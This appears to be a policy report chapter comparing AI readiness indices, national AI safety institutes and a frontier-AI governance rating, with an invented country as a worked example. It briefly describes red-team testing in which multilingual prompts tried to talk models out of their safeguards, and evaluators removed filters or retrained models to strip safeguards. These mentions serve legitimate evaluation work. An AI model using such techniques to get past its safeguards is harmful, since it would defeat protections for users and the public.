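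Egypt's full mark means that it met the pillar's criteria for vision, resources and cooperation. The mark doesn't show that Egypt has an AI law, that a regulator has examined any AI system, or that the strategy has achieved anything. The closest evidence on regulation is Egypt's Governance score of 67.5, lower than those of Rwanda, Nigeria and Kenya.

The full mark also has a limited effect on Egypt's total, contributing 10 of about 59.1 points. If Egypt had scored zero on Policy Capacity, it would have ranked about 72nd instead of 52nd. That is a large difference for documents alone, but to climb further Egypt would have to improve its infrastructure and AI industry, where it scores below 50.

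Most news coverage gives different figures for Egypt because Oxford Insights first published the index in December 2025 with incorrect scores. Credit Libanais, a Lebanese bank, reported Egypt's total as 57.53, and Middle East AI News put it in 51st place. The corrected report, published in January 2026, raised Egypt's total by about a point and a half, but its rank fell one place because other countries' scores changed too.

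The correction affected some countries much more. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, reported that the Philippines ranked 49th, which implies that it had been 56th the year before. The corrected table places it 43rd, a rise of 13 places, but the text of the corrected report still gives the rise as seven.

### Why the 2024 and 2025 ranks don't compare

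The 2024 edition had 40 indicators in three pillars: Government, Technology Sector, and Data and Infrastructure. Each pillar counted for a third of the total, according to *Data Critique*, a page on a University of California, Los Angeles site. The 2025 edition addresses a new question, has 69 indicators in six pillars with unequal weights, and covers seven more countries. Some recent research mixes up the two editions. Prabhakar and colleagues, for example, describe the 2025 edition as examining government capacity, the technology sector and data infrastructure, which are essentially the 2024 pillars.

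Between the 2024 and 2025 editions of the Oxford Insights index, Egypt moved from 65th to 52nd, China from 23rd to 8th, and Spain from 31st to 13th. Some of this surely reflects real improvement, since Egypt published a new strategy and China's AI models became much stronger. But a country could also have climbed without changing anything if the new indicators suited it. Oxford Insights could separate the two effects by rescoring the 2024 evidence with the 2025 method. Until someone does, a minister can't be sure that a rise of ten places came from a new policy.

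### Low-income countries in the Oxford index

The 25 low-income countries average about 21.8 out of 100, compared with 29.1 for sub-Saharan Africa as a whole. Rwanda (74th) and Ethiopia (91st) are the only low-income countries in the top 100. Eight of the ten lowest-ranked governments are in low-income countries, and nine of the 25 score zero on Policy Capacity.

A donor who looked only at Uganda's rank, 113th, would miss its unusual mix of scores. Uganda scores 12 on Policy Capacity but 70.8 on Public Sector Adoption, slightly above the United Kingdom's 68.9. The Public Sector Adoption pillar includes online government services, which a country can build well without an AI strategy.

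Other scores are harder to explain. Tuvalu, one of the smallest countries, scores 39.5 on AI Infrastructure, slightly more than Kenya or Nigeria. North Korea scores 33.8 on Development and Diffusion, ahead of Rwanda. Population-adjusted measures could explain Tuvalu's score, and estimates for missing data could explain either one. These two pillars make up half the total, so small differences in total score between poor countries deserve little weight.

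Iida and colleagues admit that China's score probably understates its abilities, because its government discloses little and outsiders can't easily see how it uses AI. Poor governments that publish very little are likely to have the same problem, and they lack a research record like China's to correct the impression.

### The IMF's index and its old survey data

The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* combines data from eight institutions, as of 2023, in four equally weighted parts: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour markets, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The IMF rescales each indicator to a range from 0 to 1, then scores each part as the simple average of its indicators.

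As in the Global Index, the individual indicators end up with very unequal weights. Digital infrastructure has ten, so the number of fixed broadband subscriptions counts for 2.5% of the total. Regulation and ethics has only two entries:

- how well the legal framework adapts to digital business models, from a World Economic Forum survey
- government effectiveness, and voice and accountability, from the World Bank and the United Nations

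If each entry counts once, the survey question makes up 12.5% of the index, five times as much as broadband subscriptions. If the IMF counts government effectiveness and accountability separately, the question makes up 8.3%.

Neither entry records whether a country has an AI law, a data protection authority or anyone to enforce the rules. Slides from a 2024 IMF statistics forum also criticize this part for relying mainly on perceptions and not accounting for existing laws. Passing a strict AI law would change a government's score only if the people whose opinions go into the data then rated its institutions more highly.

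Perception data can capture things that documents don't show, such as a law that everyone knows the courts ignore. In that respect, the IMF's measure may reflect working capacity better than a count of strategies does. But respondents asked about digital business models judge how well the law suits new businesses, not how well it protects the public. General scores for government effectiveness also can't show whether a regulator understands AI.

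The survey data are also old. The IMF uses the latest year available for each indicator, and its links for the World Economic Forum questions lead to data for 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT and nearly all AI legislation. A low-income country that has reformed its laws since 2019 would get no credit for those reforms on the survey question. The same survey supplies five more indicators, on graduates' skills and labour markets.

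Missing data are a further problem for the poorest countries. Since a revision in December 2024, the IMF has marked a part of its index as unavailable if a country has data for less than a quarter of that part's indicators, and the country then gets no overall score. Afghanistan, Somalia and South Sudan lost their overall scores this way. But one indicator makes up half of the regulation and ethics part, so a single indicator is enough for a score. A country missing from the World Economic Forum survey could therefore still get a regulation score based only on general views of its government.

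The IMF asks users to treat its index as a guide to areas for improvement rather than as a ranking. It also acknowledges that some indicators reflect debatable judgements. For example, countries score higher when individual firms set wages, although it notes that centralised bargaining can protect workers' rights and encourage retraining.

The index mostly separates rich countries from poor ones. A World Bank blog post on the 2023 scores found that high-income countries dominate the top and that most low- and middle-income countries trail far behind. More usefully, the post suggests comparing each country's score with what its economic structure would predict. This would show a low-income government whether it is doing better than similar countries, which its raw score can't.

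### Three indices with narrower coverage

The AGILE Index measures governance more directly. Its four pillars cover a country's level of AI development, the conditions for governing AI, the instruments its government uses, and how effective they are. The first edition, released in February 2024, covered 14 countries. *AGILE Index 2025* (2025) covers 40, from several income levels and regions, and groups its indicators into 17 dimensions. Its evidence includes policy documents and data on governance.

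Including the level of AI development in an index helps readers see whether a country's rules have kept pace with its industry. But it also means a country can score higher by having more AI rather than better oversight.

The OECD.AI Index measures governments against the OECD's recommendation on AI, a set of principles and policies they have agreed to follow. The OECD says the index combines existing indicators from its AI policy observatory with new ones. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) lists research and development, infrastructure, governance, accessibility and the policy environment among the index's dimensions. The index therefore covers both what governments do and what their AI sectors produce.

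The published table covers 38 countries. The OECD also has 38 members, none of them low-income, so the index probably has little to offer Malawi or Chad for now. Its method might still be useful to them, because checking a government's progress against specific commitments it has signed up to is fairer than comparing it with the best-performing country.

The AI and Democratic Values Index, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American non-profit, focuses on rights. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) classes it as a governance index rather than an adoption index. The Center's researchers answer the same set of questions about each country, including whether the government has endorsed international AI principles, the public can take part in making AI policy, an independent body oversees AI, and people have a legal right to an explanation of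 automated decisions. They then sort countries into tiers.

Tiers are a sensible response to weak data because they don't imply that a country scoring 31.3 governs AI better than one scoring 30.9. But a small change near a boundary can move a country into another tier, while a large improvement within a tier has no effect on its placement. Some of the questions are also easy to satisfy. Endorsing a set of principles, for example, takes far less work than keeping an independent oversight body staffed every year.

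*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of AI sovereignty, describes a gap that all these indices share. Tran examined indicators from the OECD, the IMF and the World Bank for signs that institutions can learn from mistakes. The indicators cover a country's resources and formal arrangements, but mostly not whether anyone can correct a faulty system or stop using it. For example, a ministry that runs its benefits system on a foreign company's cloud service may have to rewrite software, move large amounts of data and retrain staff in order to leave. If it can't afford this, it has little power over its supplier, whatever its laws allow.

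### Scoring what the rules require

Prabhakar and colleagues try to avoid some of these problems by scoring only the text of a country's policies. Their framework has five categories (risk and safety, feasibility, scope, users' rights, and social and economic effects) and 25 criteria, each divided into sub-criteria.

An assessor starts by fixing a cutoff date and listing all the official documents in force or adopted by then, including laws, strategies, budgets and guidance. This stops the assessor from adding a favourable document after seeing a poor result. The assessor then gives each sub-criterion a score from 1 to 5:

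| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | A defined search finds no relevant provision |
| 2 | The documents mention the issue but commit nobody to anything specific |
| 3 | There is a concrete provision with important gaps |
| 4 | Clear provisions cover the main points and explain how they operate |
| 5 | Detailed provisions name who is responsible and what procedure they follow |

Assessors must cite the provision that supports each score. By default, each category counts for 20% of the total, and the criteria within a category count equally. Prabhakar and colleagues allow other weights only if assessors declare them in advance and also report the default result.

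The framework separates how detailed a rule is from whether it is binding. Singapore's voluntary guidance on AI is very specific, so it can score well on detail and lower on legal force. Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act is a statute but has no fines or criminal penalties for companies. The Global Index gives points for a binding law whether or not it carries penalties, whereas Prabhakar and colleagues score enforceability separately, based on how an authority would detect a breach and what it could do about it.

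The score leaves out wealth and computing power, which the other indices tend to combine with regulation, so a poor state with well-designed rules could outscore a rich one without them.

The framework also handles missing evidence better. If an assessor can't tell whether a provision exists, perhaps because nobody on the team can reliably read the document's language, they mark the item "not scorable" instead of giving it a 1. They then leave it out, adjust the remaining weights and report how much of the framework could be scored. Indices that rely on imputation replace a missing value with an estimate that looks like any other number.

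Prabhakar and colleagues warn that the steps between their framework's scores aren't necessarily equal, so going from 1 to 2 may mean more or less than going from 4 to 5. Their formula averages the scores anyway, which treats the steps as equal. They also say that the scores should be compared with evidence on implementation and that several assessors still need to test the framework. Until they do, nobody knows whether two assessors would give the same country similar scores.

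### One country on six instruments

Ovanda is an invented low-income country. It published an AI strategy last year that names a lead ministry and promises a training programme. It has no AI law. Its data protection authority has nine staff, who settled 40 complaints last year and made a bank withdraw a faulty credit-scoring system. Only one person in five uses the internet.

| Instrument | What would earn Ovanda credit | What would count against it or go unrecorded |
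|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index | The strategy, and probably its data protection rules | Poor connectivity lowers the score; the bank case probably goes unrecorded |
| IMF AI Preparedness Index | Any good opinion of its government in the survey data | Poor connectivity lowers the score; the strategy and the authority have no entry of their own |
| AGILE Index | The strategy, as a governance instrument | Its small AI sector; it may not be in the sample at all |
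| OECD.AI Index | Policies that match the OECD's recommendation | Weak infrastructure and research; it is probably not in the table |
| AI and Democratic Values Index | Endorsed principles, public consultation and perhaps the authority's independence | The lack of AI legislation; the authority's workload |
| Framework of Prabhakar and colleagues | Specific commitments in the strategy, and the data protection law's duties and remedies | The lack of binding AI rules; whether the authority does its job |

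Suppose Ovanda has some money to spend on improving its Oxford Insights score. If it starts with the low-income average of 21.8, it would rank about 164th. An updated strategy with a budget and a cooperation agreement might raise its Policy Capacity score from 20 to 70, which would add five points to its total and lift it to about 142nd.

The government could instead hire nine more investigators for the data protection authority. The hiring itself would not change the country's score on the IMF's index. It could raise the score under the framework of Prabhakar and colleagues if an official budget documented the new posts. However, institutional capacity is one of six criteria in its category and makes up 3.3% of the total, so raising that criterion from 2 to 4 would add less than 0.1 to a score out of 5. The investigators would probably do more to help people whose loan applications the next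 faulty system rejects.

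## What a safety institute needs, and how institutes are compared

Ovanda's nine investigators barely show up in any national index, but staff numbers are one of the first things people compare between AI safety institutes. A headcount alone can mislead. A hundred engineers without access to unreleased models can only test products already on sale, and a team of two with full access could test very few models. Comparisons are more useful if they measure eight things separately: technical staff, budget, computing power, access to models, legal powers, independence, published evaluations and effect on decisions.

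### Staff, money and computing power

The UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), says it has "100+ technical staff". DSIT (2026), the department's annual report published in July, gives much the same figure. However, another page on the institute's website still gives the number as "over 30", although the page also carries news from February 2026. A researcher who used that figure would understate the team by about two thirds.

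Even a current headcount may include part-time staff, people on loan from other employers and people with a second job. The institute's chief technology officer, for example, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. A better indicator is the number of full-time equivalents who design and run tests (two half-time posts count as one), with staff on loan listed separately. This number still doesn't measure skills, and ten specialists in language models may not be able to run a biosecurity test.

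The best indicator of an institute's financial resources is what it spent in its last completed financial year. Announcements are less reliable because they may cover several years or include money for other bodies. The UK institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year and also cites more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers. In February 2026 it announced that one grant programme, the Alignment Project, was worth £27 million after new partners joined. Adding that £27 million to the institute's budget would count other organisations' money.

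Spending is also hard to compare between rich and poor countries. Engineers may earn much less in Lilongwe than in London, but a graphics processor costs at least as much.

Figures for computing power are the most misleading. The UK institute has "priority access" to over £1.5 billion of computing, about 23 times its annual funding, but that is the value of national programmes it shares with other users. Processor hours used for tests each year or computing spending per evaluation would be better measures, though both can understate the work of an institute that runs many of its tests on developers' computers.

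### Access, legal powers and independence

Testers who see a model before its release can warn the developer or the government while there is still time to change something. After release, anyone can pay to use the model, but the developer's safety filters may block requests that testers need to make. A good indicator of access would therefore record, for each model, how many days before release the testers received it and whether they could switch the filters off. DSIT reports that the institute has "access agreements with the major frontier developers". That is an achievement, but agreements can differ greatly in depth, and counting them would give two days with a filtered version the same weight as two months with full access.

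Agreements also depend on the companies' continued goodwill. A legal power to demand documents or a copy of the model would be more secure. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission such powers, letting it request information from the providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. The best indicator for legal powers is how often an authority has used them, since a power on paper is only formal capacity. However, a low number is ambiguous, because the power's existence may be enough to make companies cooperate.

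An institute's independence can be limited by ministers, who can appoint its head and delay its reports, and by AI companies, which control access to their models and employ many of the people it wants to hire. The UK institute sits inside a ministry, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Their experience is a large part of why the institute is competent, so it would be unfair to mark it down for hiring them. A more informative test of independence is whether the institute can publish an unfavourable result without anyone's permission, and whether it ever has.

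### What one British evaluation required

Published evaluations are easy to count. DSIT says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, but that total doesn't show how thorough the tests were. In July 2026, the institute published a research briefing on this problem in tests of how well models can attack computer systems. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the institute argues in the briefing that anyone reading an estimate of a model's cyber risk should consider how much computing the testers used. Developers and policymakers who rely on cheaper tests risk underestimating what a model can do.

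Testers typically give an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps without help, a simulated network to break into. Each step uses tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Testers limit how many tokens the agent can use and record a failure if it reaches the limit before succeeding. If a model needs 40 million tokens to complete an attack, a team with a limit of 10 million will report that it failed, and a team with a limit of 100 million will report that it succeeded. Both teams report honestly, but a minister who saw only the first report would be wrongly reassured.

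Finding this out takes several of the eight components at once. The team needs engineers who can build realistic networks and tell whether a model was stuck or close to succeeding. It also needs access to a version of the model that won't refuse to attempt an attack, and money for the longer runs. The institute notes that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

Some results should stay private, because a detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help attackers. The Canadian institute has argued for openness about an evaluation's aims and methods while holding back sensitive details, such as test questions on chemical weapons. An institute that publishes little may therefore be idle or doing sensitive work, and a count of reports doesn't show which.

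An institute's effect on decisions matters most and is the hardest component to measure. A good indicator would be the number of times a developer, regulator or ministry changed a plan after seeing a test result, with the evidence for each case. This count can still mislead, because a company may say a test influenced it when it had already planned the change. The UK institute says its work with companies supports their safety decisions, but DSIT doesn't track this in its main performance indicators. The institute's work falls under the outcome "technology you can trust", whose only key indicator is the share of adults who report potentially harmful content or behaviour online. That share could rise or fall for many reasons unrelated to testing advanced AI.

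### Ten arrangements in 2026

The table compares the form of ten arrangements as of October 2026. It leaves out staff and budgets because governments count them differently and aggregator websites give conflicting, sometimes implausible budget figures. The last column shows membership of the international network of institutes in July 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Body | Set up or announced | Where it sits | What its work rests on | Network member |
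|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | 2023 | Science and technology ministry | Agreements with developers | Yes, coordinator |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 2023, under another name | National standards agency | Agreements with developers | Yes |
| European Union | European AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | Legal powers under the AI Act | Yes |
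| Japan | AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Public agency for information technology | Guidance and research | Yes |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | 2024 | University research centre | Guidance and research | Yes |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | 2024 | State-funded research institute | Research and evaluation | Yes |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Innovation ministry, with research partners | Research | Yes |
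| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | 2025 | Government programme working through universities and other partners | Research | No |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | 2025 | Industry and science ministry | Advice to government and regulators | Yes, since 2024 |
| Kenya | None; a draft policy proposes one | Proposed in 2026 | Special Envoy on Technology represents the country | No law yet | Yes, since 2024 |

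The bodies in the table do different jobs. The European AI Office is partly a regulator, while the Singaporean institute is a university centre that develops test methods. Ranking them by staff would mostly favour governments that gave one body more functions. For a government deciding what to build, the column on where each body sits may be more useful than any ranking, because it shows that an institute need not be a new agency.

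### The international network and its joint tests

In November 2024, nine governments and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. In December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety" from the name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a press release issued after a meeting in San Diego, presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing and names the UK as coordinator.

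Members have run joint tests, in which teams in several countries test the same models and compare results. Around the launch, specialists from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore's institute then led a larger exercise on languages, with Kenya among the participants. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts and put them to two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Human reviewers and another AI model both graded the answers.

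The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others. The AI grader's reliability also varied by language, so a team that relied on it alone could have misjudged a model in the languages where the fewest outsiders would notice. A later exercise tested AI agents on problems such as fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

The language exercise is especially relevant to poorer countries. Both models were open-weight, so anyone could download and run them without special access. The scarce resource was people who could translate a prompt naturally and judge whether the answer was harmful.

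In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide is for independent evaluators and covers four tasks: setting the aims of a test and choosing suitable benchmarks, making results comparable, getting the best performance from a model, and keeping proper records. Governments outside the Network can use it too.

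Membership of the network shows little more than that a government has named someone to take part. The founding statement, published in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), covers "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices". It also describes all of them as technical organisations, although Australia had no institute until more than a year later and Kenya still has none. India has an institute but isn't a member, so an index that gave points for membership would credit Kenya but not India with this kind of capacity.

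Membership can still help a country build capacity, since a small team gains test methods and colleagues in other countries. But no low-income country has joined so far. Kenya, the only African member, is lower-middle-income.

### What Kenya has

Kenya sent its Special Envoy on Technology, Ambassador Philip Thigo, to the Network's launch. *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*, a report by the state-run Kenya News Agency, called this a historic step. Four months later, the government launched a national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030. According to the OECD's summary, the strategy calls for "AI risk and safety mechanisms". International Science Council (2026) reported that the government hadn't yet set a timeline for the task force that would help oversee the strategy.

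Kenya's Cabinet set up a standing committee on AI on 30 June 2026, according to *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (CIPIT, 2026), an analysis from a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. In July the government published a draft policy on AI and other emerging technologies. *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans’ data* (Ogada, 2026) reported that a Kenya AI Safety Institute "will also be created" to check high-risk systems for bias, security and ethical compliance before wide deployment. Techpoint Africa's *Kenya’s draft AI policy is open for public feedback* lists the institute's proposed tasks as testing models, red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), benchmarking and tracking incidents.

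Kenya has a seat in the Network, a strategy and a proposal for an institute, but no formal institute. In its *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy invited the public to comment on the draft policy until 4 August. The ministry has since told a Senate committee that the policy is in its final stages, according to iAfrica's *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (2026). On 7 October, the committee recommended that the Senate shelve a separate AI bill until the policy is ready. The High Court has given government and Parliament until 13 May 2027 to finish a legal and policy framework.

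Funding is also uncertain. The strategy needs about 152 billion shillings over five years, but the 2026/27 budget allocates nothing specifically to it, according to Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* (2026).

The institute would also be one of several proposed AI bodies, since the draft policy provides for a steering committee and a national council, and the Senate bill would create an AI commissioner. *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy* (Kambua, 2026) sets out the objections of CIPESA, an African internet policy organisation. CIPESA points out that many Kenyan institutions already lack resources. It also doubts that the council would be independent enough, and wants it to have explicit authority to audit systems, obtain information, enforce rules and report directly to Parliament. A safety institute would depend on those powers,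 because if it found a serious fault in a lender's software, someone would need the authority to make the lender fix it.

Kenya is also building relationships abroad. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) quotes Thigo as saying that talks on AI safety gained momentum after a session between the Kenyan and French presidents. On 22 September, Kenya signed a declaration with Anthropic, an American AI company, that covers AI safety and evaluation, skills, research and public services. Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026) notes that the declaration does not yet commit the parties to specific projects. iAfrica's *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (2026) adds that nobody has announced any funding, computing or timeline.

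Earlier that month, Anthropic had reported that someone in Kenya was using its model Claude to write batches of 50 political posts designed to look spontaneous, ahead of the 2027 election. The company found no evidence that the government was involved or that the posts reached real users. iAfrica reasonably sees the disclosure as a sign that Anthropic can detect misuse, but Kenya learned about the operation because the company chose to publish it. An institute that relied on Anthropic for tools and training would find it harder to check such a report or criticise the company.

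### What a small team can afford to test

Whether a poor country can afford to evaluate AI depends on the type of test, because computing costs vary widely. Suppose Ovanda wants to know whether a health chatbot gives safe advice in four local languages. Its team writes 500 questions and asks the model each one three times in every language, because models can answer the same question differently. At 400 tokens each, the 6,000 answers total 2.4 million tokens, which would cost about $5 at an assumed price of $2 per million. If two people grade every answer and take two minutes each, the grading takes 400 hours, or ten weeks' work for one person. Almost the whole cost is skilled labour in the local languages, which is available in Ovanda but mostly not in a London laboratory.

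A serious cyber evaluation with 50 simulated attacks, ten attempts at each and 50 million tokens per attempt would use 25 billion tokens. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, that would cost $125,000 for one model, not counting pay for the engineers who built the simulations. Cutting the token budget per attempt would save money but make the model look less dangerous than it is.

Open-weight models make more tests possible. A team can run them on its own computers, so it can keep the same version for years, test it without the developer's permission and avoid sending sensitive questions abroad. It can also retrain the model to see how easily someone could remove its safeguards. A model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes about 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each, which fits on one good graphics processor. One with 400 billion takes about 800 gigabytes,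 which requires at least ten processors with 80 gigabytes each. A university department can therefore run small open-weight models, but it would need rented machines or a shared regional centre for the largest.

Test results from open-weight models don't automatically apply to the closed models that many people use through an app. They may not even apply to a product built on the same model. A ministry's chatbot, for example, also has instructions, a database and perhaps a translation tool, any of which can go wrong. Singapore's institute has published guidance for the Network on testing whole systems, which recommends realistic test environments and a mix of automatic and human grading. A small team that can visit the clinic where staff use the chatbot may be able to test it better than a larger team abroad.

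France's institute also gives advice on testing with limited resources. It advises evaluators to settle first which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. It then recommends starting with light tests, testing further only where those find something, and reporting the limits of the work. This is good advice for a low-income country, but it works better for some risks than for others. A light test can show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Chichewa, but a light cyber test that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety.

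### An institute or another kind of body

The case for testing AI in low-income countries is largely that foreign institutes miss problems there. CIPESA's research found that content moderation on major platforms mainly serves the Global North, and that many AI systems used in Africa were trained on data that don't reflect local conditions. A system that passes a test in English may still fail in Tigrinya. Without local tests, governments that buy AI from abroad often have to rely on the seller's word that a product works. Local test results would give them evidence to use in contract negotiations, which local courts and newspapers could also examine.

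None of this requires a new national institute, and there are good reasons not to start with one. A country may have only a few dozen people who can evaluate AI systems. If a new institute hires five of them from the data protection authority and the central bank, the country's testing capacity hasn't grown, and the agencies that can order a company to stop have lost those experts. An institute also needs a director, a building and a budget every year, and a donor may pay for only the first two years. It is unlikely to get early access to the most advanced models, since companies have little commercial reason to offer it. Governments may also be tempted to copy the structure of the British institute without the staff and access that make it useful.

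A unit inside an existing regulator has legal powers from the first day. Kenya's data protection office, for instance, is already drafting guidance on how the Data Protection Act applies to AI at every stage. However, the unit's powers are limited to that regulator's mandate. A data protection authority can act on a loan system that misuses personal data, but it may have no power over a chatbot that gives harmful medical advice.

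A regional body could spread the cost of engineers and computing across many countries, and Kiswahili, Hausa and French are each spoken in several of them. Some people have proposed a safety task force under an African AI Council. But a regional body would have to satisfy many governments, and it couldn't compel a supplier in Malawi or Chad unless national law gave effect to its findings.

A university hub is the cheapest option where a university already employs linguists and computer scientists, and Singapore and India both work through universities in some form. Its staff can publish freely where academics can safely criticise the government. However, a hub has no powers over companies, and it may close when its grant ends. Eswatini has chosen a standards centre instead. The centre aims to reduce dependence on outside assessments and help African businesses adopt AI responsibly, according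 to Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*. Standards help buyers, but somebody still has to check whether a product meets them.

Much of the disagreement depends on which risk a government has in mind. If it worries most about dangerous capabilities in the newest models, a small national team will add little to what the British, American and European bodies can find, and joining a regional group that receives their results is a better use of money. If it worries about the imported systems that its own ministries and banks use, local testing is hard to replace. Ovanda is probably in the second category. It could add three evaluators to its data protection authority, pay university linguists to write and grade test questions, and share the questions with neighbouring countries that speak the same languages. The authority has ordered a bank to withdraw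 a faulty system before, and it could then support such an order with its own test results.

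## Scoring countries' readiness for frontier AI risks

Testing a chatbot in local languages covers only part of what can go wrong. A state may also need to make companies report failures, order a supplier to switch off a faulty system, or warn its neighbours about a new kind of fraud. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (dated November 2026) rates 24 countries on arrangements like these. The ratings concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day and the systems built on them, and exclude military uses.

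The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. The report's writing group came from the Conference's staff, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and two Beijing universities. Zeng Yi, the institute's dean, co-leads the programme with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. More than 50 experts discussed the report's framework at a symposium in March (World Internet Conference, 2026). The listed contributors include Huawei, Tencent and Smart Africa.

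### How a country gets its tier

The assessment has six dimensions, divided into 22 indicators, which contain 130 yes-or-no items, such as whether the country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. The 24 countries therefore have 3,120 answers in total. For each answer, the researchers record who published the evidence, its title, date and web address, and why it supports the answer. Laws and institutions count if they existed on 31 August 2026. Enforcement, emergency exercises and similar actions count only if they took place between 1 January 2024 and that date.

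Each indicator then gets one of five tiers, S, A, B, C or D, with S the highest. The researchers don't add up points. Every tier has its own conditions, and they check them from S downwards and stop at the first tier whose conditions the country meets. The conditions for incident reporting are typical:

| Tier | What the country needs |
|---|---|
| S | Everything in tier A, plus arrangements for passing on incident information, and either coverage of near misses or an official response to an incident listed in a public database |
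| A | An official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and a published record of handling a specific incident |
| B | A channel, a duty or an information-sharing arrangement; or both a handling record and a response to a listed incident |
| C | A handling record or a response to a listed incident |
| D | None of these |

In this scoring, a country can't get above tier B with a law alone. This is stricter than the Global Index on Responsible AI, which gives a workshop as many points as a working regulator, and it brings the top tiers closer to measuring working capacity. In the lower tiers, formal measures can still score higher than practical experience. A government that opens a reporting website nobody has used gets a B, while a regulator that has investigated a real incident without such a website may get a C.

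Ovanda, the invented low-income country, shows how abruptly a country's tier can change. It has a national strategy, and its data protection authority has issued an order against a bank's credit-scoring system, but it is in tier D on the indicator for laws and policies. Tier C requires ethical principles as well as a strategy, the higher tiers require AI legislation or rules, and general data protection law doesn't count. If the government submitted an AI bill to parliament, Ovanda would jump straight to tier A, because a bill satisfies the condition on rules even if it hasn't passed, and the order against the bank satisfies the condition on enforcement.

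According to the appendix, researchers used unnamed "supporting tools" to organise the information, then verified and reviewed the evidence. The appendix doesn't state how many researchers worked on each country, whether two people rated the same country separately, or how they settle disagreements. Yes-or-no items probably reduce the room for dispute, since anyone can look up whether a country belongs to a standards committee. But other items need judgement, such as whether a public body is "equivalent" to an AI safety institute. The report includes the items and tier rules but not the evidence record, so an Ethiopian official who disagreed with a "no" would struggle to find out what the researchers had looked at.

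A "no" also means only that the researchers found no evidence of an arrangement in the listed sources. The World Internet Conference acknowledges that the arrangement may still exist.

### What the ratings show

The researchers treat tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". For each dimension, the table gives the share of ratings in those two tiers and the indicators on which the most and fewest countries reached them.

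| Dimension | Share in tiers S and A | Most countries | Fewest countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 of 24) | Resources and implementation capacity (7) |
| Risk monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Spotting and monitoring risks (16) | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| Coordination and capacity-building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Sharing risk information and joint exercises (7) |
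| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and safety commitments (10) | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research and risk modelling (11) | Deployment controls (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about a third) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

The figure for institutions looks strong mainly because of standards, where a country can earn much of the credit by adopting international standards word for word and joining the relevant committee. Only seven countries have stable arrangements for resources and implementation capacity. Tier A on that indicator requires a permanent body or post for AI governance, binding rules for the government's own use of AI, and at least one of dedicated funding, a public register of government systems, training for civil servants, or an audit report.

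Poverty can't explain most of these gaps. Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income and six of the 24 have stable incident reporting, so at least seven high-income countries lack it. By the same reasoning, at least six high-income countries fall short on resources and implementation. Rules are also more common than enforcement in the Global Index, which covers far more poor countries.

The World Internet Conference asks readers not to treat the ratings as a judgement or ranking of any country. It calculates no country totals and lists countries alphabetically within income groups. Readers could still rank countries by counting how many top-tier ratings each received, but nobody has argued that 22 such different indicators deserve equal weight.

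### Three countries and a claim about income

The report does, however, compare income groups. It finds that high-income countries are the best prepared. Lower-middle- and low-income countries, which it groups together, have about the same overall readiness as upper-middle-income countries but do worse on technical safety and accountability.

That group consists of Egypt, Ethiopia and India. Ethiopia is the only low-income country, since Egypt and India are lower-middle-income. Low-income economies make up 11% of those the World Bank classifies, but about 4% of this sample (one of 24 countries).

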